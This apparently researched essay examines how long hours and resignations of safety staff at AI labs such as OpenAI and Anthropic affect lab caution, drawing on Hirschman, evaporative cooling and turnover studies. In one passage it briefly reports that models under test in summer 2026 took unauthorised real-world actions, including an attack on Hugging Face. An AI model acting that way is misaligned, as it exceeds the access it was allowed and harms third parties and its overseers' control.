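Long hours could also make a lab more cautious. Suppose two safety researchers would prefer to work 45 hours a week and, like the associate in the rat-race example, find a 65-hour week as unpleasant as losing $40,000 a year. Both could earn as much working 45 hours elsewhere. One values helping to prevent a catastrophe at $60,000 a year, and the other values it at $10,000. If the lab raises its hours from 45 to 65, the first will stay and the second, who cares less about safety, will leave.

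Some evidence supports this. Josh Batson gave Anthropic's ethical aims as a reason for working hard, and obstetrics attracted many female doctors despite its very long hours.

The staff who remain could become more cautious by about as much as critics of long hours fear they will become less cautious. If the most cautious third of the staff left at 10% a year and everyone else at 20%, average caution would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations in three years. If those rates were swapped, it would fall by about 0.12. No lab has published figures that show which group leaves faster.

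Long hours select for commitment of any kind. Someone worried about the dangers of AI has a strong reason to work 65 hours a week, but so does someone convinced that their lab must build AGI before its rivals. A lab with very long hours might therefore keep both its most worried and its most ambitious people, while losing those who regard the work as an interesting job. Those people could be useful in a safety review, because an engineer who doesn't see the next launch as a turning point in history may find it easier to say that the model isn't ready.

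Commitment to safety doesn't always lead to caution about releases, either. A researcher may approve a model they have doubts about because they believe the world is safer if a careful lab stays ahead. In Weber and colleagues' formula, this researcher may dislike risk as much as anyone but expects a large benefit from the release.

Commitment also cannot free up the time that caregivers have to spend on care. The commitment hypothesis therefore fits best for people who could work 80 hours but would rather not, and worst for caregivers, whom the original claim is mainly about.

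People who put up with a lab's long hours because they believe the work makes AI safer have much less reason to stay once they stop believing it. They can often do similar work at a non-profit or a government institute, possibly for fewer hours. Shorter weeks would do little to keep someone who had lost confidence in how the lab made decisions.

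## How the departure of worried staff affects those who stay

When a researcher resigns because they no longer trust a lab's decisions, they won't be there to object to the next launch. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that such resignations weaken protest within the group left behind, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that they make that group's beliefs more extreme.

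### Exit and voice

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality tend to complain most effectively, but for the same reason they are often the first to leave. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly for years although lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who would have complained loudest switched to lorries, so the railway's managers had less reason to improve.

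If labs work the same way, objections inside them should become fewer and weaker after the most worried staff resign. A few resignations could even stop everyone else from objecting. Suppose ten researchers want to sign a letter against a launch, but each will sign only if at least seven others do. While all ten work at the lab, each can count on nine others, so they all sign. If three resign, each of the remaining seven can count on only six others, so nobody signs.

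Hirschman thought the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Few employees can threaten to leave as credibly as an AI researcher with rival offers. Loyalty helps too, because loyal people put off leaving and try to fix things first. His prediction that departures weaken voice would be less plausible if the people who left a lab had rarely objected to anything, or if protest inside the lab held steady or grew after they left.

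A person can keep protesting after resigning. Hirschman pointed out that nobody can fully escape an organisation whose products affect everyone. Someone who quits a lab still has to live with the models it releases, and so has a reason to continue criticising it from outside.

### Evaporative cooling

In a blog post called *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky suggested that a group can become more extreme after events contradict its beliefs because its doubters leave, much as a trapped gas cools when its fastest atoms escape and take more than their share of the energy. Psychologists had described a doomsday cult whose members became more fervent after the world failed to end, and thought the members were justifying their past commitment. Yudkowsky proposed instead that the doubters had left, which raised the group's average fervour even if nobody believed more strongly than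 before. In the terms used earlier, this is a selection effect. A treatment effect could follow, because the remaining members had no doubters to restrain them and their discussions could make them more extreme still.

One departure can also cause another. Suppose ten employees rate from 0 to 10 how sure they are that their lab should keep racing its rivals, and they answer 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The average is 6.2. Suppose also that anyone more than 2.5 points below the average feels out of place and resigns. The person who answered 2 leaves, and the average rises to 6.7. The person who answered 4 was 2.2 points below the average before but is now 2.7 points below it, so they leave too. The average settles at 7.0 without anyone changing their mind.

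Yudkowsky's post offers an analogy and some anecdotes, not measurements. It is also hard to apply to a lab, because a lab's staff share several beliefs. If the people most afraid of AI leave, the remaining staff should be more relaxed about it. If the departures are mostly people who doubt that their company should build it first, those who stay should be keener to race but may be just as afraid. The theory can explain almost any outcome unless someone specifies the belief in advance. People usually worry that a lab's remaining staff will underestimate the danger, and finding that those staff are as frightened as the people who left would count against that version of the theory.

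### Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. That August, he estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company and that only about 16 of them remained. AGI safety aims to keep future human-level systems from causing a catastrophe. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that those who left had not coordinated their departures but were "individually giving up".

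Losing 14 of 30 people within months is a lot for any team. But the count is an estimate by Kokotajlo, a former employee, and without a figure for the rest of OpenAI, it can't show how much faster safety staff were leaving than their colleagues. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its existing models.

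Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

Kokotajlo had raised his concerns within OpenAI before he resigned. In October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a Chinese summary on Huxiu, he recalled that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed and then doing nothing. If so, OpenAI lost a critic when he resigned, but his criticism had already stopped having much effect.

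Protest inside the labs continued after his resignation. Barrabi (2024) reported in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* that current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2024 demanding "a right to warn" the public.

Kokotajlo warned that the people still at OpenAI risked groupthink, because the majority there decides which views count as reasonable. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument, but Kokotajlo also blamed incentives. People whose pay and status depend on winning the race to AGI have a reason to conclude that winning it is good for humanity, even if none of their colleagues leave.

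### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon built models rather than reviewing them, researching pretraining, the first main stage of training, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. Four months later he resigned in a series of posts that Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build such AI first.

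Huxiu reports that Coxon made up his mind after discussing the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Some people in the conversation no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would take superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Leaving early cost him money, which makes his explanation more believable, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of what a well-placed employee expected Anthropic to do.

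### The reasons people give

The table sorts ten departures by the main reason each person gave publicly. It includes Lilian Weng and Jan Leike, discussed earlier, and several others who left with warnings. Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and that even a responsible lab had to speed up when others cut corners (Fortune, 2025). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR and explained why in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

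| Person | Employer | Year announced | Main reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2024 | The company was not preparing for AGI, and its leaders did not act on concerns | Distrust of leadership |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety | Distrust of leadership |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | 2025 | The race pushes every lab to speed up | Strategy |
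| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | 2026 | None specified | Unclear |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines | 2026 | Stress and workload were more than her health could sustain | Health |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | 2026 | Labs need independent checks | Strategy |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | 2026 | Labs should not race to self-improving AI | Strategy |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI | 2026 | Disputed | Dismissal |

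CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for breaking its rules on sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. By either account, they did not choose to leave because of long hours.

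Nobody in the table gave hours as the main reason for leaving, and only Weng mentioned workload. Nobody gave a better offer as the main reason either, though Weng was back at OpenAI within days. The New York Magazine interviews follow the same pattern, at least in Huxiu's summary. Some of the eight feared losing control of the technology, some opposed military work, and others thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, came closer to citing hours when he criticised a culture of constant sprinting, but he objected that it left too little time to consider fundamental changes to safety.

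These public cases can't show how common each reason for leaving is. The Greek article *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) lists Coxon and nine other researchers because they resigned and raised the alarm, so such a list would leave out an engineer who left quietly to see more of their children.

### Why hours may matter more than people say

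Even employees who speak publicly about leaving may have reasons not to mention their hours. Saying that the work was too hard could put off the next employer, and it sounds trivial beside a warning about human extinction. Some departing employees have also had to consider whether criticizing the company would lose them their shares. When Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI made keeping vested shares conditional on a promise not to disparage the company. He refused to sign but eventually kept his shares.

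Long hours can also contribute to a resignation without the person realizing it. The safety researcher in the earlier example valued helping to prevent a catastrophe at $60,000 a year, and found a 65-hour week as unpleasant as losing $40,000. Suppose a decision by the lab's leaders shakes the researcher's confidence and halves the value they place on this work to $30,000. The researcher resigns and truthfully says they have lost faith in the leadership. But they would have stayed if the job had required 55 hours a week, which they would have found only as unpleasant as losing $10,000.

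There is no sign that this was true of Coxon, though it could be true of many people who leave over strategy. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he traced his decision to a particular conversation about the company's plans. The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to Coxon, many of his colleagues in the industry talked of "crunchtime" and the "endgame", by which they meant the approach of self-improving models rather than their working hours.

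A lab could learn more by asking former staff, confidentially and some months after they leave, whether they would have stayed in the same job at 50 hours a week. Asking only why they left would miss anyone like the researcher in the example.

### What the remaining staff said

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two senior researchers who stayed publicly backed parts of his warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. This suggests that resignations don't always silence the people who stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity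 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Other AI lab employees had similar worries. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays Axios's finding, from more than two dozen sources, that by November many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models.

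All this came after more than two years of public resignations over safety, so it is good evidence against the simplest version of evaporative cooling, in which the frightened people leave and the complacent ones remain. Hubinger's estimate is, if anything, higher than the typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites. That answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

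It doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim. In the summer of 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing took unauthorised actions in the real world, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Such incidents could have raised the average level of worry among the remaining staff by more than the departures of worried colleagues lowered it. The 1,300 signatures are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed.

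The belief that became stronger among those who stayed may have been about whether to build AI, rather than how dangerous it is. Coxon described people at Anthropic who understood the risk and still thought they had to win the race. If employees who reject that reasoning keep leaving, the remaining staff could be very worried about AI and still agree almost unanimously that they should build it. A survey that measured only how dangerous staff think AI is would miss this change.

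Staff can also speak freely without having influence. Coxon told New York Magazine that Anthropic's staff argued a great deal and wrote essays for one another. He said that one person could, with enough politeness, tell another that they were about to destroy the world, and then both would hang up the Zoom call. Hirschman was concerned with whether protest changes what an organisation does, and the record on that is mixed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in the month Coxon resigned, but it did so after poor test results, and no public evidence links the decision to employees' objections.

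The risks of speaking out may also differ between companies. Hubinger and Marks criticised their employer's whole industry and kept their jobs, at least at the time. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out, but colleagues who believe the researchers' account will be more careful about what they say, whether or not it is true.

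### Whether worried staff should leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern deep learning, asked staff who prioritize safety to leave. In an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he argued that safety work inside the labs was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that people inside had far more information and resources than the public, but he thought that non-profits could build safer AI with more time and people. Bengio has an interest in the matter, since he founded one of those non-profits, LawZero, and was inviting people to join organisations like it.

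The usual argument for staying is that someone worse will take the job. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop. Suppose a careful tester has a 30% chance of catching a serious problem each year, and a typical replacement 20%. Staying then raises the chance of catching one by 10 percentage points rather than 30. If the lab would take six months to fill the post, staying adds 20 points in the first year, because the replacement would be there for only half of it.

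The same reasoning gives people who build models much less cause to stay. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his caution could do little for safety review, and his departure may have slightly slowed the capability work. Leaving also gave him a much larger audience than any internal memo could, as his announcement had more than 115 million views within days. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for builders than for the testers and reviewers who can delay a release, unless the lab ignores what they find.

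Worried people may also stay for reasons that have little to do with their influence. Coxon said that working at a lab was one way to cope with feeling powerless, because watching the next model train can make a person feel safer. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that the AI safety field as a whole leans too far towards cooperating with labs. Working with labs brings status, and Douglas thinks junior researchers are too cautious about criticising them. If he is right, people will overrate the case for staying.

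Hirschman described American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Each could believe they would do more good by staying, while the government came to treat them as its official dissenters. Their colleagues knew what they would say and could discount it in advance. A lab could likewise discount a safety team's warnings if it came to expect them before every launch.

A reviewer can reduce that danger by deciding beforehand what would make them resign and telling their managers. This keeps the threat to resign credible, and objections get much of their force from that threat. It works only if the reviewer means it and the lab would struggle to replace them.

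The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, predicts that all worried staff will eventually leave because they conclude that they can't help. Many worried people were still at the labs in late 2026. But testing the prediction would require following the same people for several years, since new recruits with the same fears could hide a steady loss.

### Moves from one lab to another

Some of the people Kokotajlo counted as lost to OpenAI stayed in the industry. Jeff Wu, whom Goldman names among those who had left, worked at OpenAI for six years, including on the team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. He joined Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. Coxon also went from OpenAI to Anthropic before giving up on both companies.

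When cautious staff move between labs, the danger can increase even though the total number of cautious people stays the same. Suppose two labs each have five reviewers, three of whom would hold back a doubtful model, and each lab decides by majority. If a cautious reviewer at the first lab swaps jobs with a bolder one at the second, six of the ten reviewers are still cautious, but the first lab now has only two of them and will release the model. The second lab's fourth cautious reviewer doesn't change its decision, because three were already a majority.

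This sorting might also intensify the race between labs. Wu told New York Magazine that OpenAI justified its work mainly by the benefits of AI, while Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil. If cautious staff keep moving to the lab they consider most responsible, its rivals will have fewer of them, and that lab's belief that it must stay ahead of less careful companies will become more accurate.

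Benton's move has a different effect, because METR doesn't compete with the labs. Anthropic lost a safety researcher, but METR, which has criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports, gained someone who knows how the company works. Benton thinks the public will not support limits on AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so no other lab gained a cautious employee when he left Anthropic.

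## What turnover does to an organisation's knowledge and error rates

An employee who resigns takes away whatever they knew but never wrote down. Studies of the harm this does in shipyards, factories, shops and software projects have found anything from no harm to serious harm, but none was done at an AI lab.

### What a departing employee takes away

Whether knowledge survives a resignation depends on where the organisation keeps it. Suppose a bridge inspector discovers that one sensor reads too high in cold weather. If the inspector tells nobody, the organisation loses that knowledge when the inspector leaves. A note in the manual remains, but it helps only if a successor reads it. If the inspector programs the monitoring software to correct the reading, nobody needs to remember the fault. And if the team checks every sensor by hand each winter, a successor will probably find the fault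 again.

If software corrects for a faulty sensor and someone replaces the sensor ten years later, the correction will turn good readings into bad ones. Only a person who knows why the correction exists would think to remove it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in programming. When developers leave, a project loses their knowledge of the decisions they made, and the code they leave behind is useful only while somebody has the skill to use or improve it.

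Equipment preserves some of an organisation's knowledge. *Organizational Learning Curves* (Epple, Argote and Devadas, 1991) tested how much by studying the transfer of know-how between two shifts at one factory. Both shifts used the same machines, so if the machines had preserved all the know-how, the new shift should have matched the first immediately. Much of the know-how carried over, but not all of it.

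### How fast factories forget

A factory usually needs less labour for each unit as it builds more of them. Economists traditionally measured its experience by counting everything it had ever built, which implies that it never forgets. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple allowed experience to decay. They studied the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty ships, a type of cargo ship, during the Second World War, and calculated each yard's stock of experience as

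Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here Kₜ is the stock in month t, qₜ is the yard's output that month, and λ is the share of the previous month's stock that the yard keeps. If λ is 1, the yard loses no knowledge. The researchers looked for the value of λ that best explained each yard's output, given its labour and equipment.

Their estimate was about 0.75. A yard that stopped building ships would therefore keep only 0.75¹², or 3%, of its experience after a year.

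In 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard applied a similar formula to the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner. Lockheed built about 250 of them. At first each aircraft took less labour than the one before, but when Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the labour per aircraft rose again, which a formula without forgetting can't easily explain. Benkard estimated λ at about 0.96 a month, which implies that Lockheed kept around 61% of its experience from one year to the next. Lockheed also introduced a new version of the aircraft, and experience with the old version helped only partly with the new one.

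After three months without work, an organisation would have 42% of its experience left at the rate of forgetting estimated for the shipyards, and 88% at the rate estimated for Lockheed.

Neither estimate isolates the effect of departures, because λ also reflects skills that fade among people who stay and tools or plans that go missing. Benkard thought layoffs and turnover were a likely cause of the lost knowledge at Lockheed. But at the shipyards, Argote and colleagues found that neither hiring nor departures helped to explain productivity, possibly because much of the work was simple enough to teach quickly.

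Another problem with the shipyard data is that output per worker exaggerates what a yard learned if the yard sped up partly by building worse ships. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used newly available records to show that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, equipment per worker also rose and the ships got worse. Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures, which threatened the crew's lives. Thompson (2007) estimated that the yards forgot much more slowly than Argote and colleagues had found.

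### Device failures after payday

Safety review depends more on avoiding errors than on output per worker, so studies of defects are more relevant to it than studies of productivity. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) followed nearly 50 million mobile devices through four years of use and traced each one back to the assembly line and week that produced it. The factory was in China, and the data cover 44 assembly lines and about 52,000 workers over 40 weeks, according to an earlier version of the paper (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020).

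Workers there tended to wait for their monthly pay before quitting. On average, 2.9% of a line's workers left in the week before the payday week and 9.3% in the week after it. Devices made in the weeks after payday were 10.2% more likely to need repair or replacement than those made in the weeks just before it.

Paydays follow the calendar, so the resignations that come after them can't be a response to bad devices. The researchers used this timing to estimate that each extra percentage point of weekly turnover made failures 0.74 to 0.79% more common. The manufacturer kept the actual failure rate confidential, but if it were 5%, for example, ten extra points of weekly turnover would raise it to about 5.4%.

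Every device had passed strict tests before it left the factory. The test equipment showed only "pass" or "fail", so inspectors' inexperience can't explain the result. Moon and colleagues think the cause was tiny flaws, such as a slightly misplaced battery, that do damage only after long use. Managers knew that a wave of resignations was coming each month and moved experienced workers to the critical stations, yet the effect remained. The company had not known about the effect, even though it monitored quality closely.

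The payday estimate assumes that payday affects quality only through resignations. If workers are also more tired or distracted after they are paid, the estimate is too high. The researchers therefore looked separately at all the other weeks and found that each extra percentage point of turnover was associated with 0.21 to 0.44% more failures, about a quarter to three-fifths of the payday estimate. Turnover seems to do harm at any time of the month. The payday estimate is higher either because payday also affects quality in other ways or because losing many people at once is worse than losing a few at a time.

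Turnover did harm in other weeks too, which suggests that failures did not rise only because the most skilful workers left after payday. The researchers conclude that lost experience matters more than lost talent.

No lab is likely to lose people as fast as this factory did. At its average rate of 5.1% a week, about 93% of a group of workers would leave within a year. A lab whose attrition rose from 10% to 20% a year would lose about 0.2 percentage points more of its staff each week. If turnover affected errors as it did at the factory, they would become less than 0.2% more common, too small an increase to notice. But the factory had broken its work into standardised tasks that a newcomer could learn quickly. Losing someone whose job takes years to learn could do far more damage.

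### Departures and arrivals in software

Software developers need longer to learn their work, and the studies of them disagree. In the best-known study, Audris Mockus (2010) examined a large software project at Avaya, a telephone equipment company. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reports that customers were more likely to find defects in code when people had recently left the organisation maintaining it. An influx of newcomers did not seem to increase defects, perhaps because they started with simple tasks.

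Code complexity was the main driver of defects, but Mockus's measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was. Those measures included other changes besides departures, so departures alone explained less.

In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues found the reverse in five open-source projects. They divided each project into modules and compared two consecutive six-month periods. For each module, they counted the lines of code that newcomers added or deleted in the second period, and the lines that people who then left had changed in the first. They measured quality by the number of later bug-fixing changes relative to the module's size.

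Modules with more work by newcomers needed more bug fixes. The relationship was clear in three of the five projects, and weaker or uncertain in the other two. Work by people who had left showed no clear relationship with bug fixes in any of the five.

But modules where long-standing contributors were busy also needed more bug fixes, and this was clear in four projects. Newcomers may have been working on the busiest code, where everyone makes more mistakes. The researchers tried to separate the effect of newcomers from other influences, such as a module's size, but their models were too poor to use.

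In a third study, *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) repeated Mockus's analysis as closely as they could on Google's Chrome browser. After adjusting for how many developers shared responsibility for each part of the code, they unexpectedly found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects.

| Study | Software | Departures | Arrivals |
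|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus | Avaya's switching system | More defects | No increase |
| Foucault and colleagues | Five open-source projects | No clear relationship | More bug fixes |
| Donadelli and colleagues | Google Chrome | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |

The circumstances of the studies may explain some of the disagreement. Donadelli and colleagues point out that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing and laying off many people when Mockus studied it, while Chrome was growing rapidly. In a layoff, several people who know the same code can leave at once, and those who stay can become demoralised. Open-source contributors often discuss their decisions in public, so a successor can look up the reasons. Contributors who leave may also return or answer questions by email.

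None of the three studies had anything like the payday pattern to separate cause from effect, but together they give reason to doubt that departures always cause errors, even in skilled technical work.

### The Columbia accident

NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch, insulating foam from the external fuel tank had broken through the heat protection on a wing. The accident can look like a clear case of lost expertise, because NASA had spent the previous decade shrinking the shuttle workforce. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recorded a fall from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, or 42%. The number of NASA's own employees on the programme fell by 55%.

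Several reviews had called the cuts safe. One concluded in the mid-1990s that NASA could remove another 5,900 people without compromising safety, and NASA did so over the next two years. A committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight. An independent safety panel replied that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". At the Kennedy Space Center, separate teams of government and contractor engineers had always checked each other's work. José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton because he feared that NASA would end this practice to save money.

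The board blamed the accident on years of tight budgets, shifting priorities and schedule pressure, along with a culture that relied on past success instead of sound engineering. It did not conclude that departures caused the accident. Warwick, who covered the report for FlightGlobal, quotes the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, describing the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", which was mainly a loss of routines.

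NASA also failed to use knowledge it still had. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's criticism that managers did not draw on the wide range of expertise they needed to judge the foam strike. Keeping more experts would not have helped if managers had ignored them too.

One episode in the board's report fits the idea of lost expertise much better. During the flight, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model calibrated on far smaller pieces of debris. Boeing had recently moved responsibility for Crater from the California team that knew it best to its Houston office, where the engineer who ran it had little experience with it. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model tended to overestimate.

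The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, by the eve of the accident, several NASA practices from the time of the 1986 Challenger disaster had returned, including schedule pressure and "a silent safety program". The board also described organisational culture as a force that can persist even when key people move elsewhere. An organisation can therefore lose technical knowledge through turnover and still keep its bad habits.

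Other commentators put more weight on staff cuts than the board did. IFPTE, a union that represents NASA engineers, supported most of the board's conclusions but stressed the effects of downsizing and outsourcing. It had an interest in opposing both. In 2009 the political scientists Julianne Mahler and Maureen Hogan Casamayou argued that NASA had learned some of the lessons of Challenger and later lost them. Their claim about forgetting is stronger than the board's, and it is hard to test on a single organisation.

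The NASA case is good evidence that an organisation can weaken its checks for years while reviewers keep finding that nothing important has been lost. It is weaker evidence about resignations, because NASA chose to cut these jobs.

### Newcomers who keep an organisation learning

Some turnover may also help. The people who leave may be the most dissatisfied, and those who stay for decades may hold on to outdated knowledge. The organisation theorist James March explored the second possibility in 1991 with a computer simulation.

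March's model has a reality with 30 features, each of which is either +1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every feature, or no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", its official set of beliefs, much like a company's manuals and accepted practices. In each period, people adopt some of the code's beliefs. The code in turn learns from anyone whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own. If k more of these people disagree with the code on some feature than agree with it, the code changes its belief with probability

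1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p measures how readily the code learns. If p is 0.5 and k is 3, the probability is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

The code stops improving once everybody believes it. Suppose it is right about 24 features and wrong about six. If all fifty people have adopted all 30 beliefs, nobody is more accurate than the code, so nobody can correct the six errors. Now suppose a newcomer arrives with random beliefs, which are at first much less accurate than the code. After adopting 29 of the code's beliefs, the newcomer may still hold one of their own that is right where the code is wrong. The newcomer is then right about 25 features, so their beliefs can be used to improve the code.

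In March's model, moderate turnover made an organisation's official beliefs more accurate when staff adopted them quickly. When staff adopted them slowly, turnover did harm, because staff already disagreed enough for the official beliefs to keep improving. Turnover helped most when reality kept changing, because without newcomers everybody came to share the same beliefs, which became steadily less accurate.

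The average newcomer in this model knows less than the person they replace, and the organisation gains only from differences in how the two think. An employer that hires people who think like its existing staff, as Schneider's theory predicts, would lose knowledge through turnover and get little of the benefit. If long hours also deter people with different priorities from applying, the benefit shrinks further.

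March's result comes from a simulation, so it can't be used to determine the best rate of turnover for a real organisation. The simulation's periods don't correspond to months or years. A newcomer in the simulation can also replace a veteran without disrupting anyone else's work, and every belief is equally important. In a real organisation, one wrong belief about a rare danger may matter more than twenty correct ones about everyday work. Still, AI models change quickly, and a reviewer who has used the same tests for five years may be slower than a newcomer to notice that the tests no longer work.

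### Average effects, and shops that followed procedures

Across many industries and types of organisation, those with higher turnover tend to perform slightly worse. Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw combined the results of 110 independent samples in 2013 and found an average correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance. On this estimate, an organisation with turnover one standard deviation above average would perform 0.15 standard deviations below average, and turnover would explain only about 2% of the differences in performance. Another 2013 meta-analysis, by Julie Hancock and colleagues, found an average correlation of −0.03.

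Even these modest figures may overstate the harm, because people also leave organisations that are already doing badly. But most of the studies measured outcomes like profit, sales or productivity. Many things besides turnover affect a company's profit, so a serious loss of knowledge in one small team could easily have no detectable effect on it.

Park and Shaw found correlations of −0.15 for resignations and −0.17 for layoffs, but only −0.01 for dismissals. Organisations presumably dismiss people they can do without, but also lose some they need through resignations and mass layoffs. If long hours make people resign, the relevant correlation is −0.15.

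In a 2008 study, Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman followed the American stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced where managers let staff depart from the chain's standard procedures, but higher turnover did no measurable harm where managers enforced them.

Managers who enforce procedures may also be better at training people or planning shifts, so the procedures may not explain the whole effect. Ton and Huckman also limited their conclusion to work that involves repeating known tasks. A newcomer to a shop can follow written instructions and unpack a delivery about as well as a veteran, but instructions can't cover a problem that nobody has met before.

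### When departures do the most damage

An organisation's overall attrition can be a poor guide to how much knowledge it loses, because the loss depends heavily on how many people know each thing. The table shows the chance that everyone who knew a particular fact will have left after three years, assuming people leave independently and nobody passes on what they know.

| People who know it | 10% leave each year | 20% leave each year |
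|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 49% |
| 2 | 7% | 24% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3% |

Two organisations with the same attrition can lose very different amounts of knowledge, depending on how many people share it. Knowledge that five people share is fairly safe even if a fifth of the staff leave each year, while knowledge that only one person has is at serious risk even if only a tenth leave.

To protect itself against turnover, an organisation needs to record the reasons for its procedures as well as the steps. When developers left Avaya, their code stayed behind, so if their departure caused defects, it was probably because the company lost their understanding of why the code was written as it was. A procedure usually records what to do, which is enough while conditions stay the same. But each time a lab considers changing a threshold, safety reviewers have to decide whether an old rule still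 applies, which requires knowing why the rule was made.

The loss is worse for knowledge of rare events, because staff get little practice in handling them. A shop assistant who unpacks deliveries every day soon learns whatever a departing colleague knew about the job. But if experience fades at 4% a month, as Benkard's estimate implies, an organisation keeps 23% of what it learned from an event three years ago, unless something similar has happened since. The loss is also hard to detect, because a newcomer who would mishandle an emergency may appear competent for years, while one who unpacks a delivery wrongly will hear about it the same day.

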